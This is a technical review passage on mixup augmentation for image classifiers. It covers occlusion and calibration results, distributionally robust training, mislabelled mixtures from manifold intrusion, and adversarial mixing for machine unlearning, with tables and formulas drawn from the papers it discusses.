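The results on occlusion are more favourable. Qin and colleagues covered random patches of the test images and measured accuracy as the covered share grew. On CIFAR-100 with Swin-Tiny, AdAutoMix's lead over AutoMix rose from 1.65 points on whole images to 5.56 points with 70 per cent covered (46.48 against 40.92 per cent accuracy). With 90 per cent covered, both methods scored below 10 per cent accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on bird photographs showed a similar pattern, with a lead of 4.53 points when half of each image was covered. Hard masks may teach the classifier to use whatever part of an object remains visible.

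Plain mixup does not give this benefit. Jin and colleagues ran the occlusion test on ImageNet with DeiT-Small but did not include AdAutoMix. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with columns for the share of the image covered.

| Training method | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 75.46 | 67.94 | 60.42 | 51.65 | 34.08 |
| Plain mixup | 78.74 | 71.85 | 62.40 | 51.45 | 33.08 |
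| CutMix | 80.16 | 72.92 | 64.63 | 55.95 | 39.69 |
| MergeMix | 80.70 | 76.21 | 70.71 | 65.57 | 51.98 |

Mixup is 3.28 points ahead of no mixing on whole images, but the lead disappears when 80 per cent of the image is removed, and mixup is a point behind at 90 per cent. CutMix stays ahead throughout, probably because its masks remove parts of each image, as the test does, while mixup shows both images in full, only fainter.

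Occlusion scores vary widely between set-ups. With 90 per cent of each CIFAR-100 image covered, AutoMix scored 9.73 per cent on Swin-Tiny in Qin and colleagues' test and 55.61 per cent on DeiT-Tiny in Jin and colleagues' test. This gap is far larger than any difference between AutoMix and AdAutoMix, so AdAutoMix's advantage needs confirmation on other networks.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives a probability of 90 per cent, it should be correct about nine times in ten. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the n predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size n_b of each group:

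ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If every prediction has a confidence of 90 per cent and 80 per cent are correct, the ECE is 10 per cent.

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the ECE was 3.2 per cent for AdAutoMix, 3.4 for AutoMix, 4.4 for CutMix and 15.3 for plain mixup. Again, the learned mask accounts for nearly all of the improvement over mixup. On Swin-Tiny, AdAutoMix tied with FMix, which cuts its masks at random, at 9.2 per cent. The ranking of methods can also change with the network. In Jin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, plain mixup had a lower ECE than CutMix on three vision transformers trained for 200 epochs.

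Plain mixup can make calibration worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones. In *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that mixup on CIFAR-10 raised the expected calibration error from 3.34 to 14.03 per cent for clean images but lowered it from 17.56 to 12.44 per cent for corrupted ones.

The 14.03-point error on clean images must come mainly from underconfidence. The mixup model was right on 95.60 per cent of these images, so even complete certainty in every answer would make it overconfident by only 4.40 points. Underconfident predictions therefore account for at least 9.6 points of the error. This fits the mixed training labels, in which the larger share averages 75 per cent at α = 1, so the model rarely has to produce a confident answer. On corrupted images the model makes more mistakes, so lower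 confidence is more accurate.

Lower confidence can also help with inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested face classifiers on people who were not in the training data. The mixup model was less confident than an ordinary model on these people, and a confidence threshold rejected more of them.

### Training for the worst case around the mixtures

Hu and colleagues try to keep mixup's accuracy on corrupted images while correcting its confidence. Their method, DRO-Augment, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. Here the training distribution consists of mixtures:

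min_θ max_(Q: W(Q, P_mix) ≤ ρ) E_(x,y)∼Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

P_mix is the distribution of the mixtures and Q is any distribution close to it. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If no single example may move further than ρ, this is the same problem as mixing first and then attacking each mixture. Other versions limit only the total movement, so in the worst case a few examples can move a long way while the rest stay where they are.

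Kwon, Kim and colleagues had already extended this kind of training to mixup data in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* (2020). They reported significantly higher accuracy on contaminated images than their baselines achieved.

Finding the worst distribution exactly is difficult, so Hu and colleagues do not search for it. For a small movement δ, the loss changes by about ∇_x ℓ · δ, which is at most ρ times the length of the gradient if δ has length ρ. They add this bound to the loss as a penalty:

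mean loss on the mixtures + ρ × ( (1/n) Σ_i ‖∇_x ℓ_i‖^q )^(1/q)

The exponent q depends on the version of the Wasserstein distance. At q = 1 the penalty is the plain average of the gradient lengths, and a larger q gives more weight to the mixtures where the loss is steepest. For two mixtures with gradient lengths 1 and 3, the average is 2 at q = 1 and about 2.24 at q = 2.

They tested the penalty on a version of ResNet-18 with plain mixup, Manifold Mixup and NoisyMix, which mixes hidden values and adds noise. The table shows results on corrupted images as percentages. A lower ECE is better.

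| Training method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 75.45 | 17.56 | 49.40 | 27.01 |
| Plain mixup | 79.25 | 12.44 | 53.29 | 11.64 |
| Plain mixup with penalty | 80.75 | 7.25 | 54.24 | 9.80 |
| NoisyMix | 91.47 | 20.76 | 71.60 | 21.88 |
| NoisyMix with penalty | 91.72 | 7.77 | 71.46 | 12.95 |

The penalty improves calibration in every pair and hardly changes NoisyMix's accuracy. A second network, WideResNet-28×2, gave the same overall result. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the penalty lowered plain mixup's ECE from 14.03 to 7.54 per cent, which is still more than twice the ECE without mixing.

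Mixing less is simpler than adding the penalty and can reduce calibration error more. On CIFAR-10-C, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 cut NoisyMix's ECE from 21.17 to 4.17 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged (91.45 to 91.49 per cent). In the same set of runs, the penalty at α = 1 cut ECE only to 10.72 per cent. On CIFAR-100-C, weak mixing lowered ECE from 21.67 to 4.07 per cent but also lowered accuracy from 71.26 to 69.04 per cent, whereas the penalty kept accuracy at 71.20 per cent with an ECE of 14.03 per cent.

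When mixing is already weak, the penalty can worsen calibration on corrupted images. At α = 0.2, it raised plain mixup's ECE from 10.14 to 10.98 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 8.46 to 10.69 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. It lowered ECE on clean images in the same runs, so whether to use it depends on how corrupted the images are likely to be.

It is not clear why the penalty works. Hu and colleagues credit it with keeping the loss stable around each mixture, but its strength, ρ, made little difference. When they varied ρ between 0.0001 and 0.005 for plain mixup, the ECE on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 6.79 and 7.92 per cent, with no steady trend. Either a very weak penalty is enough, or something else about these training runs contributes to the improvement. All the runs used one random seed, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance.

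Their theory offers limited support. They prove that, for a suitable network, the worst-case loss comes within a certain amount of the best achievable, and that this amount shrinks roughly like

(log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)) + ρ √(log n / n) + ρ²

where n is the number of independent mixtures, d the number of input dimensions and s the smoothness of the best solution. The proof needs s to be greater than d/2. For a CIFAR image that means a function with more than 1,500 orders of derivatives, which is a very strong assumption. The bound also concerns the loss on mixtures and does not cover calibration.

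### Newer generators and the cost of training

Several generators from 2025 learn to mix examples without searching for the highest loss. *Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup* (2025) addresses models that train on one kind of image and must work on others. Its generator learns mainly from how well its mixtures fit the prediction model. The method also has an adversarial part, meant to keep the mixtures close to real data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell mixtures from real examples, and the generator learns to make that harder.

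*GeMix* (2025) uses a similar pair of networks to generate medical images. It samples a mixed label that favours one class and has the generator create an image to match, instead of blending images pixel by pixel.

The clearest gain from a generator comes when there are very few training examples. In *HydraMix* (2025), a generator combines the features of several images. With five training images per class on ciFAIR-100, a variant of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 39.05 per cent with the generator and 30.59 per cent when the same method mixed pixels directly. This 8.46-point difference is far larger than any gain of AdAutoMix over AutoMix, but it measures the benefit of learned mixing rather than of hard mixtures.

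Generators also add training time. Qin and colleagues measured training steps on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at 0.158 seconds without mixing, 0.180 seconds with AdAutoMix on two images and 0.242 seconds on three, the default. The default takes 53 per cent longer per step than ordinary training. The third image accounts for most of that increase and adds 0.16 points of accuracy. Hu and colleagues' penalty needs no generator but requires an additional gradient calculation, and an epoch on CIFAR took them about 68 seconds.

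MergeMix reduces computation by merging patches, which leaves the network with less to process. On ImageNet, DeiT-Small processed 1,592 images a second with MergeMix and about 1,375 with plain mixup or CutMix. Its accuracy was 80.71 per cent with MergeMix, 77.80 with mixup and 80.13 with CutMix.

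## When does a mixed example carry the wrong label?

A mixture can have a high loss because the classifier handles it badly or because its label is wrong. The loss alone doesn't separate the two cases, and training on a wrong label teaches the classifier a mistake. Plain mixup produces some wrong labels by chance, but searching for high-loss mixtures makes them more common.

### Mixtures that land on real examples

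The clearest case is when a mixture of two classes coincides with a valid example that has a different label, usually that of a third class. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) calls this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs, such as all images that show a digit. In the paper's illustration, an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 looks like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5.

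Suppose that each input is a single number, with class A at 0, class B at 5 and class C at 10. An even blend of A and C is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

which is exactly the B example, but its label is half A and half C. If the classifier correctly gives B 98 per cent at this point and the other two classes 1 per cent each, its loss is 0.02 on the real example and 4.61 on the mixture. A search over the ratio would be drawn to this point because the classifier is confidently right there. Training on the mixture would then lower the probability of B. A better classifier, with 99.8 per cent for B, would have an even higher loss of 6.91.

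The safeguards against uncertain labels don't solve this problem. Bunk and colleagues subtract the lowest possible loss for the label, which is 0.69 here, but that still leaves a loss of 3.91. At its default weight, AdAutoMix's teacher term cancels only 30 per cent of the loss if the teacher agrees with the classifier.

Guo and colleagues show that no classifier can fit both the data and an intruding mixture, because the label of a mixture of two classes splits the probability between them, while the correct output for a valid example puts it all on one class. They expect this conflict to cause underfitting. The table shows some of their error rates in per cent. AdaMixUp is their method, and "20%" marks datasets cut to a fifth of their training images.

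| Data | No mixing | Plain mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

Plain mixup raised the error on four of the eight data sets they tested, all of them in the table. But they did not count the intruding mixtures, and mixing that is too strong for the network could also raise the error.

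AdaMixUp uses one network to set a narrow range of mixing ratios for each pair of images and another, the intrusion discriminator, to distinguish mixtures from real images. Training pushes the first network towards ratios whose mixtures the discriminator can identify. Removing the discriminator raised the error rate from 20.97 to 24.75 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 3.52 to 3.83 per cent on CIFAR-10. The discriminator does not check labels, so it also discourages harmless mixtures that look like one of their sources. That may be why the ratios on CIFAR settled between about 0.48 and 0.52, where a blend looks least like a single photograph.

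### A data set on which mixup learns the wrong answer

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues prove in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) that intrusion can make mixup fail on its own training data. Their data set has three points on a line, with those at 0 and 2 in the first class and the one at 1 in the second.

For a continuous classifier, the best output at a point is roughly the average label of the mixtures that land near it. With a very large α, almost every mixture is an even blend, so three of the nine ordered pairs of points land at 1. The middle point mixed with itself gives the second class, while 0 with 2 and 2 with 0 both give the first. The average label at 1 is therefore two thirds first class, even though the point there belongs to the second class.

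The experiment came close to this figure. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network with 512 hidden units and measured the probability it gave the first class at the middle point, which was 0.156 at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128. The network classified the outer points correctly every time. Mild mixing is safe on this data set, but Chidambaram and colleagues also construct others on which mixup fails at α = 1.

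A mixture's label can conflict with that of another mixture as well as with that of a real example. If one class has points at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the other has points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the midpoint of each pair is (0, 0), so the same input gets both labels. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) addresses such conflicts by giving less weight to mixtures of distant examples.

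Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that if no training example lies on a straight line between another example and one from a different class, the best mixup classifier gets every training example right. This condition is much easier to meet in thousands of dimensions than in one. They trained a ResNet-18 with mixup on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with α as high as 1,024, and its accuracy on the original training images stayed within 1 per cent of its accuracy under ordinary training. In a sample of mixtures from a fifth of CIFAR-10, no mixture came closer than a Euclidean distance of 17.7 to a training image of a third class.

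They argue that this challenges Guo and colleagues' explanation for mixup's poor results on such image sets. It does make exact collisions an unlikely cause, but a blend can look like an 8 without closely matching the pixels of any particular 8 in the data. High training accuracy also does not rule out worse accuracy on new images.

### Training with mixup for too long

In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, without mirror images or other augmentation. They repeated each length of training with ten random seeds. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, although the training loss was still falling. Ordinary training showed no such decline. When they used 30 per cent of the images, the decline with mixup began earlier.

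The same happened with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and with VGG16, an older network, on CIFAR-10. On the full SVHN set, ordinary training also got worse over time, so the decline there is not specific to mixup.

Random crops and mirror images delayed the decline but did not remove it. In that test, Liu and colleagues trained on a tenth of the images for up to 7,000 epochs, about as many updates as 700 epochs on the full set. The problem therefore matters most for small data sets and unusually long runs.

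They explain the decline by label noise. They assume that every input has true class probabilities. Unless these change in a straight line between two examples, the mixed label will differ from them somewhere in between. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the probability that the mixed label and the true probabilities yield different classes. The proof works if each class is drawn at random from its probabilities, but they define it as the most likely class, and then the bound can fail. For example, if the true probabilities are (1, 0) and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3), the first class is the most likely in both, yet the theorem gives a disagreement probability of at least 0.3.

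Guo and colleagues leave the correct label undefined outside the data manifold, where most blends of two photographs lie. Intrusion is a clear labeling error, but the broader idea of label noise requires a half-cat, half-dog image to have a correct label.

To show how noise could produce a late decline, Liu and colleagues analyse a regression model with fixed features. For a single parameter θ that starts at θ₀, their solution is

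θ_t − θ* = (θ₀ − θ*) e^(−kt) + (1 − e^(−kt)) θ_noise

where θ* is the best value under correct labels, θ_noise is the shift that wrong labels cause, and k is the speed of learning. The first term shrinks as the model learns the real pattern, and the second grows as it fits the noise. With θ₀ = 0, θ* = 1 and θ_noise = 0.5, the squared error falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 0.25.

If θ_noise is −0.5 instead, the error falls steadily from 1 to 0.25 and never rises, so whether the error rises late in training depends on the direction of the noise. The paper's general theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls and then rises, but the error itself need not do the same. Experiments give better evidence of a late rise. In one, with a small regression network, the error rose late only under mixup training, and it rose earlier when λ was fixed at 0.5, where the most noise is expected.

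Switching back to ordinary training partway through avoided the decline. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late did not undo the damage. The best time to stop mixup depends on the aim, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with heavy added noise kept improving throughout the long mixup runs.

Mixup also changes the classification problem in a more regular way. Carratino and colleagues show that, averaged over partners, it moves both inputs and labels towards their means:

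x̃_i = x̄ + θ̄(x_i − x̄)

ỹ_i = ȳ + θ̄(y_i − ȳ)

Here θ̄ is the average of the larger mixing ratio, which is 0.75 at α = 1. With ten equally common classes, the correct class then has an average label of 0.775. The best classifier for this shrunken data can differ from the best one for the original data. Shrinking the test inputs in the same way is an easy way to correct part of the mismatch, and Carratino and colleagues found that it improved accuracy and calibration.

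### When an attack moves the mixture

An attack can put a mixture and its label out of step even if they matched at first. Take an example at 0, another at 10, and λ = 0.8. The mixture is at 2. If an attack adds 1 to both examples, it moves to

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3

If the original examples are at 0 and 10, a mixed point at 3 corresponds to a ratio of 0.7, but its label still uses 0.8. Moving only the first example to −2.5 creates a larger mismatch. The mixture is then at 0, the first example's original position, but the label still gives the second class 20 per cent.

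Bunk and colleagues propose a geometric label to correct this. It measures how far the attacked mixture x′_m lies along the line between two endpoints a and b:

λ_y = 1 + (a − x′_m)·(b − a) / ‖b − a‖²

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With the original endpoints, 0 and 10, the formula gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, as intended. But both the text and the algorithm in their paper use the perturbed endpoints, here 1 and 11. The result is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, the ratio they started with.

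In general, if a and b are the perturbed endpoints, the attacked mixture is x′_m = λa + (1 − λ)b by construction. Then a − x′_m = −(1 − λ)(b − a), so λ_y = λ and the correction as printed has no effect. The program may have used the original endpoints instead, but this is unclear from the paper.

On WRN-34, the geometric label changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, both under AutoAttack and on clean images. Differences this small could be chance, as one would expect if the formula left every label unchanged. Bunk and colleagues give another explanation, that a perturbation in a high-dimensional space rarely points along the line between two images.

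As a rough calculation, if two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.3 in every pixel value, a perturbation of 0.031 per pixel can shift the implied mixing ratio by at most about 0.10, and only if every pixel moves in the right direction. With random signs, the typical shift is only about 0.002. An attack that follows the gradient could cause a larger shift, but the perturbation would need to line up closely with the difference between the images to matter much.

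The usual pixel budget is also too small to cause the collisions that Chidambaram and colleagues looked for. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of at most 1.7, or about 9 after dividing pixel values by a typical standard deviation of 0.2. Both are well below 17.7. On images, searching over ratios or masks carries more risk of intrusion than a small pixel attack because it can move the mixture much further. The geometric label would not help with that, even with the original endpoints, because it would still be half A and half C at the B example in the middle of the line from A to C.

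### Relabelling the mixtures

A label based on the data can correct intrusion. Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, first fit a generative model to each class, which estimates the density p_c(x) of examples of class c at any point x. They then mix two examples as usual and give class c the weight

y_c = p_c(x) / Σ_k p_k(x)

If the classes are equally common and the densities are correct, this is the true probability of each class at x. In the example with classes at 0, 5 and 10, suppose each class has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mixture at 5 then gets a label of almost exactly B, and a classifier that correctly predicts B there no longer has a high loss.

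The formula also changes labels where there is no third class. For two normal distributions centred at 0 and 1, a mixture at position λ should have a weight for the second class of

1 / (1 + exp(−(λ − ½)/σ²))

With a standard deviation of 0.2, a mixture at 0.7 should be labelled 99.3 per cent second class, but mixup labels it 70 per cent. When classes are compact and well separated, the correct label changes abruptly near the middle of the line between them rather than gradually along it.

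Sohn and colleagues tested this mainly on tables of measurements from OpenML, a public collection of data sets. The tables they used have at most 20 input features, so collisions are much more likely than with images. In a first experiment on 38 data sets with three or more classes, they removed every mixture whose nearest real example belonged to neither source class. Accuracy rose by more than 1 point on 24 data sets and changed by less than 1 point on the other 14. This is more direct evidence of harm from intrusion than Guo and colleagues' error rates, because the experiment changed only which mixtures the model trained on.

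The main test used logistic regression on 109 data sets. It blended the new label with mixup's original label, in a proportion set by cross-validation. The table shows the percentage of data sets on which relabelling was more than 0.5 points better, about equal, or more than 0.5 points worse.

| Relabelled mixup compared with | Better | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixup | 59.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 |
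| Mixup without intruding mixtures | 56.9 | 16.5 | 26.6 |
| No mixing | 37.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Generative model alone | 44.0 | 23.9 | 32.1 |

Relabelling clearly improves on plain mixup but only slightly on training without mixing, so on this kind of data much of its benefit comes from undoing harm that mixup caused. The selection of data sets also favours relabelling, because Sohn and colleagues started with 160 and kept only those on which the generative model classified more than 95 per cent of the training examples correctly.

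Densities are hard to estimate for raw images, so the method can first train an ordinary network and fit the densities to its internal features. The new labels then depend on how that network represents blends it never trained on. The experiments relabel random mixtures. A search for hard mixtures could select points where the density estimate is wrong, and mixed examples would again carry wrong labels.

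### Hard photographs in adversarial training

A hard example may teach a model little of use even when its label is acceptable. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a model misclassified their unattacked versions during training. They then left out either the easiest or the hardest 10,000 in PGD adversarial training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under A³, an adaptive attack meant to be as reliable as AutoAttack but faster.

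| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points, so hard images help clean accuracy and hurt robustness.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. The model reached up to 100 per cent robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, but 0 per cent when they were not. It still had substantial accuracy on easy images left out of training. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68 per cent robust accuracy on the test set, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Ordinary training on the same images gave 77.60 per cent clean accuracy, almost as high as training on the 10,000 easiest.

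There is also a proof that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy in a simplified model. The proof assumes that hard examples contain no feature that survives an attack. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

Whether the hardest images harm robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget. Removing the hardest 10 per cent raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at 8/255 and 0.68 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 at 2/255. At 8/255, the benefit began to shrink once more than about 20 per cent were removed.

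Their preferred remedy keeps the hard images and softens their labels. If s is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight chosen for the hardest image, the correct class gets

1 − (1 − w)s

and the other classes share the rest equally. Hyungyu Lee, Saehyung Lee and Yoon had earlier softened labels in Adversarial Vertex Mixup, but according to a point's position rather than the image's difficulty. On CIFAR-10, the new method raised robust accuracy to 54.03 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13. Softening every label by the same average amount gave only 51.99 per cent robust accuracy, so the benefit comes from concentrating on the hard images. On SVHN, the method gained 23.7 points under PGD but 6.8 under A³, another case in which PGD alone greatly overstates an improvement.

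These results come from original photographs, and the main experiments include no mixtures. The memorisation explanation may not apply to them, because a hard photograph returns in every epoch with the same label, while mixup keeps drawing new pairs and ratios. Hardness also means something different in the two settings. Chen and colleagues' guided interpolation improved robustness by mixing images that an attack could make the model misclassify, whereas Lee and colleagues removed images that the model often got wrong without an attack.

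Another of their experiments is closer to manifold intrusion. They gave random labels to 5,000 training images and ran adversarial training as before. Robust accuracy fell throughout training when these were the easiest images, but stayed about the same when they were the hardest. An intruding mixture is likewise an easy input for the classifier with a wrong label, like the B example at 5. If the comparison holds, the mixtures to avoid are those where the classifier is confidently right but the loss under the assigned label is high.

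## How is adversarial mixing used to make a model forget data?

Hard mixtures can also limit the side effects of forgetting. MixUnlearn, which Peng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, starts from a classifier trained on all the data. It adapts AdAutoMix's mask generator to blend one image from the forget set with one from the retain set. The classifier then learns to drop the forgotten image's class from its prediction and keep the retained image's class. The idea depends on a claim about where unlearning does damage, and several studies from 2026 bear on that claim.

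### Why forgetting spreads

The most direct way to make a classifier forget is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The model uses the same weights for every image, so the change also affects images that it should still recognise. This is how catastrophic unlearning arises, and many methods try to prevent it by also training on the retain set.

Peng and colleagues argue that this protection covers too few inputs. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs has to forget cats. Training on the retained dogs preserves the model's answers for those dogs. But a new dog that looks somewhat like a cat lies between the two groups in the network's features, where the forgetting is strong and there are few retained images to preserve the model's answer. A mixture of a cat image and a dog image stands in for such a dog.

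The paper's evidence for this is a plot of the network's features after it has forgotten the airplane class of CIFAR-10. Without the loss on mixtures, bird images, which lie close to airplanes, form a looser and less distinct cluster. With the loss, the clusters look more like those of the retrained model. The comparison is only visual and doesn't include accuracy on birds.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, measured the damage to similar classes directly. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad groups of five classes each, then made it forget "aquarium fish", one of the classes in the fish group. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images. DELETE uses separate loss terms for forgetting and retention, and SalUn uses gradients to choose which weights to change.

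| Method | Aquarium fish | Four other fish classes | 95 remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.00 | 80.00 | 85.33 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 62.33 | 77.83 | 83.89 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.00 | 59.00 | 80.57 |
| SalUn | 3.00 | 34.90 | 71.78 |
| DELETE | 0.67 | 2.83 | 82.09 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.33 | 78.17 | 81.10 |

DELETE removes almost all recognition of the other four fish classes, while accuracy on the remaining 95 classes falls by only 3 points. Average accuracy over all 99 retained classes falls from 85.1 to 78.9 per cent, and it is hard to tell from this average that four classes have collapsed.

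The experiment is an extreme case, however, because all five kinds of fish share one label. A model that stops calling aquarium fish "fish" can easily stop calling sharks "fish" too. Cheng and colleagues also aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set. A model retrained without aquarium fish would still learn the label from the other four kinds, and would probably recognise many aquarium fish as fish. Part of the conflict therefore comes from asking for more forgetting than retraining would produce.

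Their method can repair the damage. It first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the 95 unrelated classes steady, then restores performance on the other fish with updates chosen to leave both losses nearly unchanged. The method requires someone to identify in advance which retained images are close to the forget set. MixUnlearn needs no such list, which is an advantage if its mixtures are good substitutes for the vulnerable images.

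### The gap to the retrained model

A fairer test of the premise compares each unlearned model with a retrained one. Dolgova and Stich (2026) did this in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, using a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. They deleted half of the training images of couches and kept the other half in the retain set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted data.

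| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels on deleted images | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

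After gradient ascent, the model's accuracy is within 1.3 points of the retrained model's on the retain set as a whole, but 33 points lower on retained couches. It recognises the deleted couches slightly more often than the retained ones. Dolgova and Stich grouped images by their similarity to the deleted ones and found that the gap to the retrained model was largest among the most similar, for both training and test images. The random-label method, however, kept accuracy on new couches within a point of the retrained model's.

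They also derive the effect in simple models. If linear regression forgets one example x_f by gradient ascent, the extra squared error on a retained example x_q, compared with retraining, is approximately

c σ² (x_q · x_f)²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c does not depend on x_q. Among examples of equal length, one with a cosine of 0.8 to the deleted example suffers 16 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.2.

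Another of their results resembles Peng and colleagues' account of the unseen dog. It applies to logistic regression with at least as many dimensions as examples, where the forget set gets random labels and the whole retain set keeps its true ones. After long training, the model agrees on average with the retrained model on every retained training example. It can still disagree on a new input, by an amount that depends on how much of that input lies along the directions of the forgotten examples. Training on retained dogs can therefore preserve the model's predictions for those dogs while its predictions for a new dog still change.

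Dolgova and Stich instead blame the labels used for the forget set, because random labels rarely match what a retrained model would predict. They train a small network, the local teacher, on the retained images closest to the forget set, and use its predictions as labels for the deleted images. With this method, accuracy on deleted couches was 53.4 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for the retrained model. When the teacher was trained on randomly chosen retained images instead, accuracy fell to 20.0 per cent.

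Other work also finds that unlearning hurts performance more on data similar to what was forgotten. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that several methods kept high accuracy on retained test images overall but lost noticeably more accuracy on those closest to the forgotten class. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models.

These are correlations within a given model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead compared six language models, which they trained on Wikipedia so that knowledge of biology overlapped with other knowledge to different degrees. They then made each model forget biology. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about four times less performance on other topics under two of three unlearning methods. Under the third,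 the loss was 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping standard errors. The training may also have changed other properties of the models. Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in distant topics, but the unlearning methods also had no training data from those three fields to help preserve it.

These studies are therefore good evidence of damage near the forget set, but none of them tests MixUnlearn's more specific assumption that blends of forget-set and retain-set images resemble the images at risk. MixUnlearn's loss also does not favour pairing forget-set images with similar retain-set images. When the model forgets airplanes, only about one mixture in nine pairs an airplane with a bird, and the rest pair it with classes such as frogs and horses.

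### When the two sets are too alike

Similarity also limits what any method can achieve. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, measure the conflict with two gradients. Let g_f be the gradient of the mean loss on the forget set with respect to the weights, and g_r the same for the retain set. A small change Δw in the weights changes the two losses by about

g_f · Δw and g_r · Δw

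Unlearning should make the change in forget loss positive without making the change in retain loss positive. If the gradients point in nearly the same direction, almost any step that raises one loss raises the other. Chen, Niu and colleagues therefore define the hardness of an unlearning problem as κ = g_r · g_f. Suppose a step may have length at most R and must raise the forget loss by at least Q. To first order, no such step can avoid harming the retain set if

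κ > √(‖g_r‖² ‖g_f‖² − Q² ‖g_r‖² / R²)

With their usual settings and both gradients at the maximum allowed length, this happens when the angle between the gradients is less than 30 degrees.

They tested the measure with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The forget set began as one whole class, and they replaced a share ρ of it with images drawn at random from the rest of the data. At ρ = 1, the forget set is a random sample from all classes and looks just like the retain set. The estimated hardness rose almost linearly with ρ, with a correlation of about 0.99.

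At ρ = 0, the new algorithm and one older method could both raise the forget loss and lower the retain loss. At ρ = 0.75, only the two versions of the new algorithm made clear progress on either aim without harming the other. At ρ = 1, neither version achieved both aims, because the one that prioritizes forgetting damaged performance on the retain set and the one that protects the retain set failed to forget. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, that updates meant to forget will damage retained performance when the two sets affect the model in similar ways.

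"Forgetting" in these tests means a higher loss, which retraining does not always produce. At ρ = 1, a model retrained without the forget set would classify it about as well as any other new images, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. Its loss on the set would rise only to its normal loss on unseen data. The failure at ρ = 1 shows that a model can't do badly on a random sample of its data while still doing well on the rest, but unlearning such a sample may still be possible.

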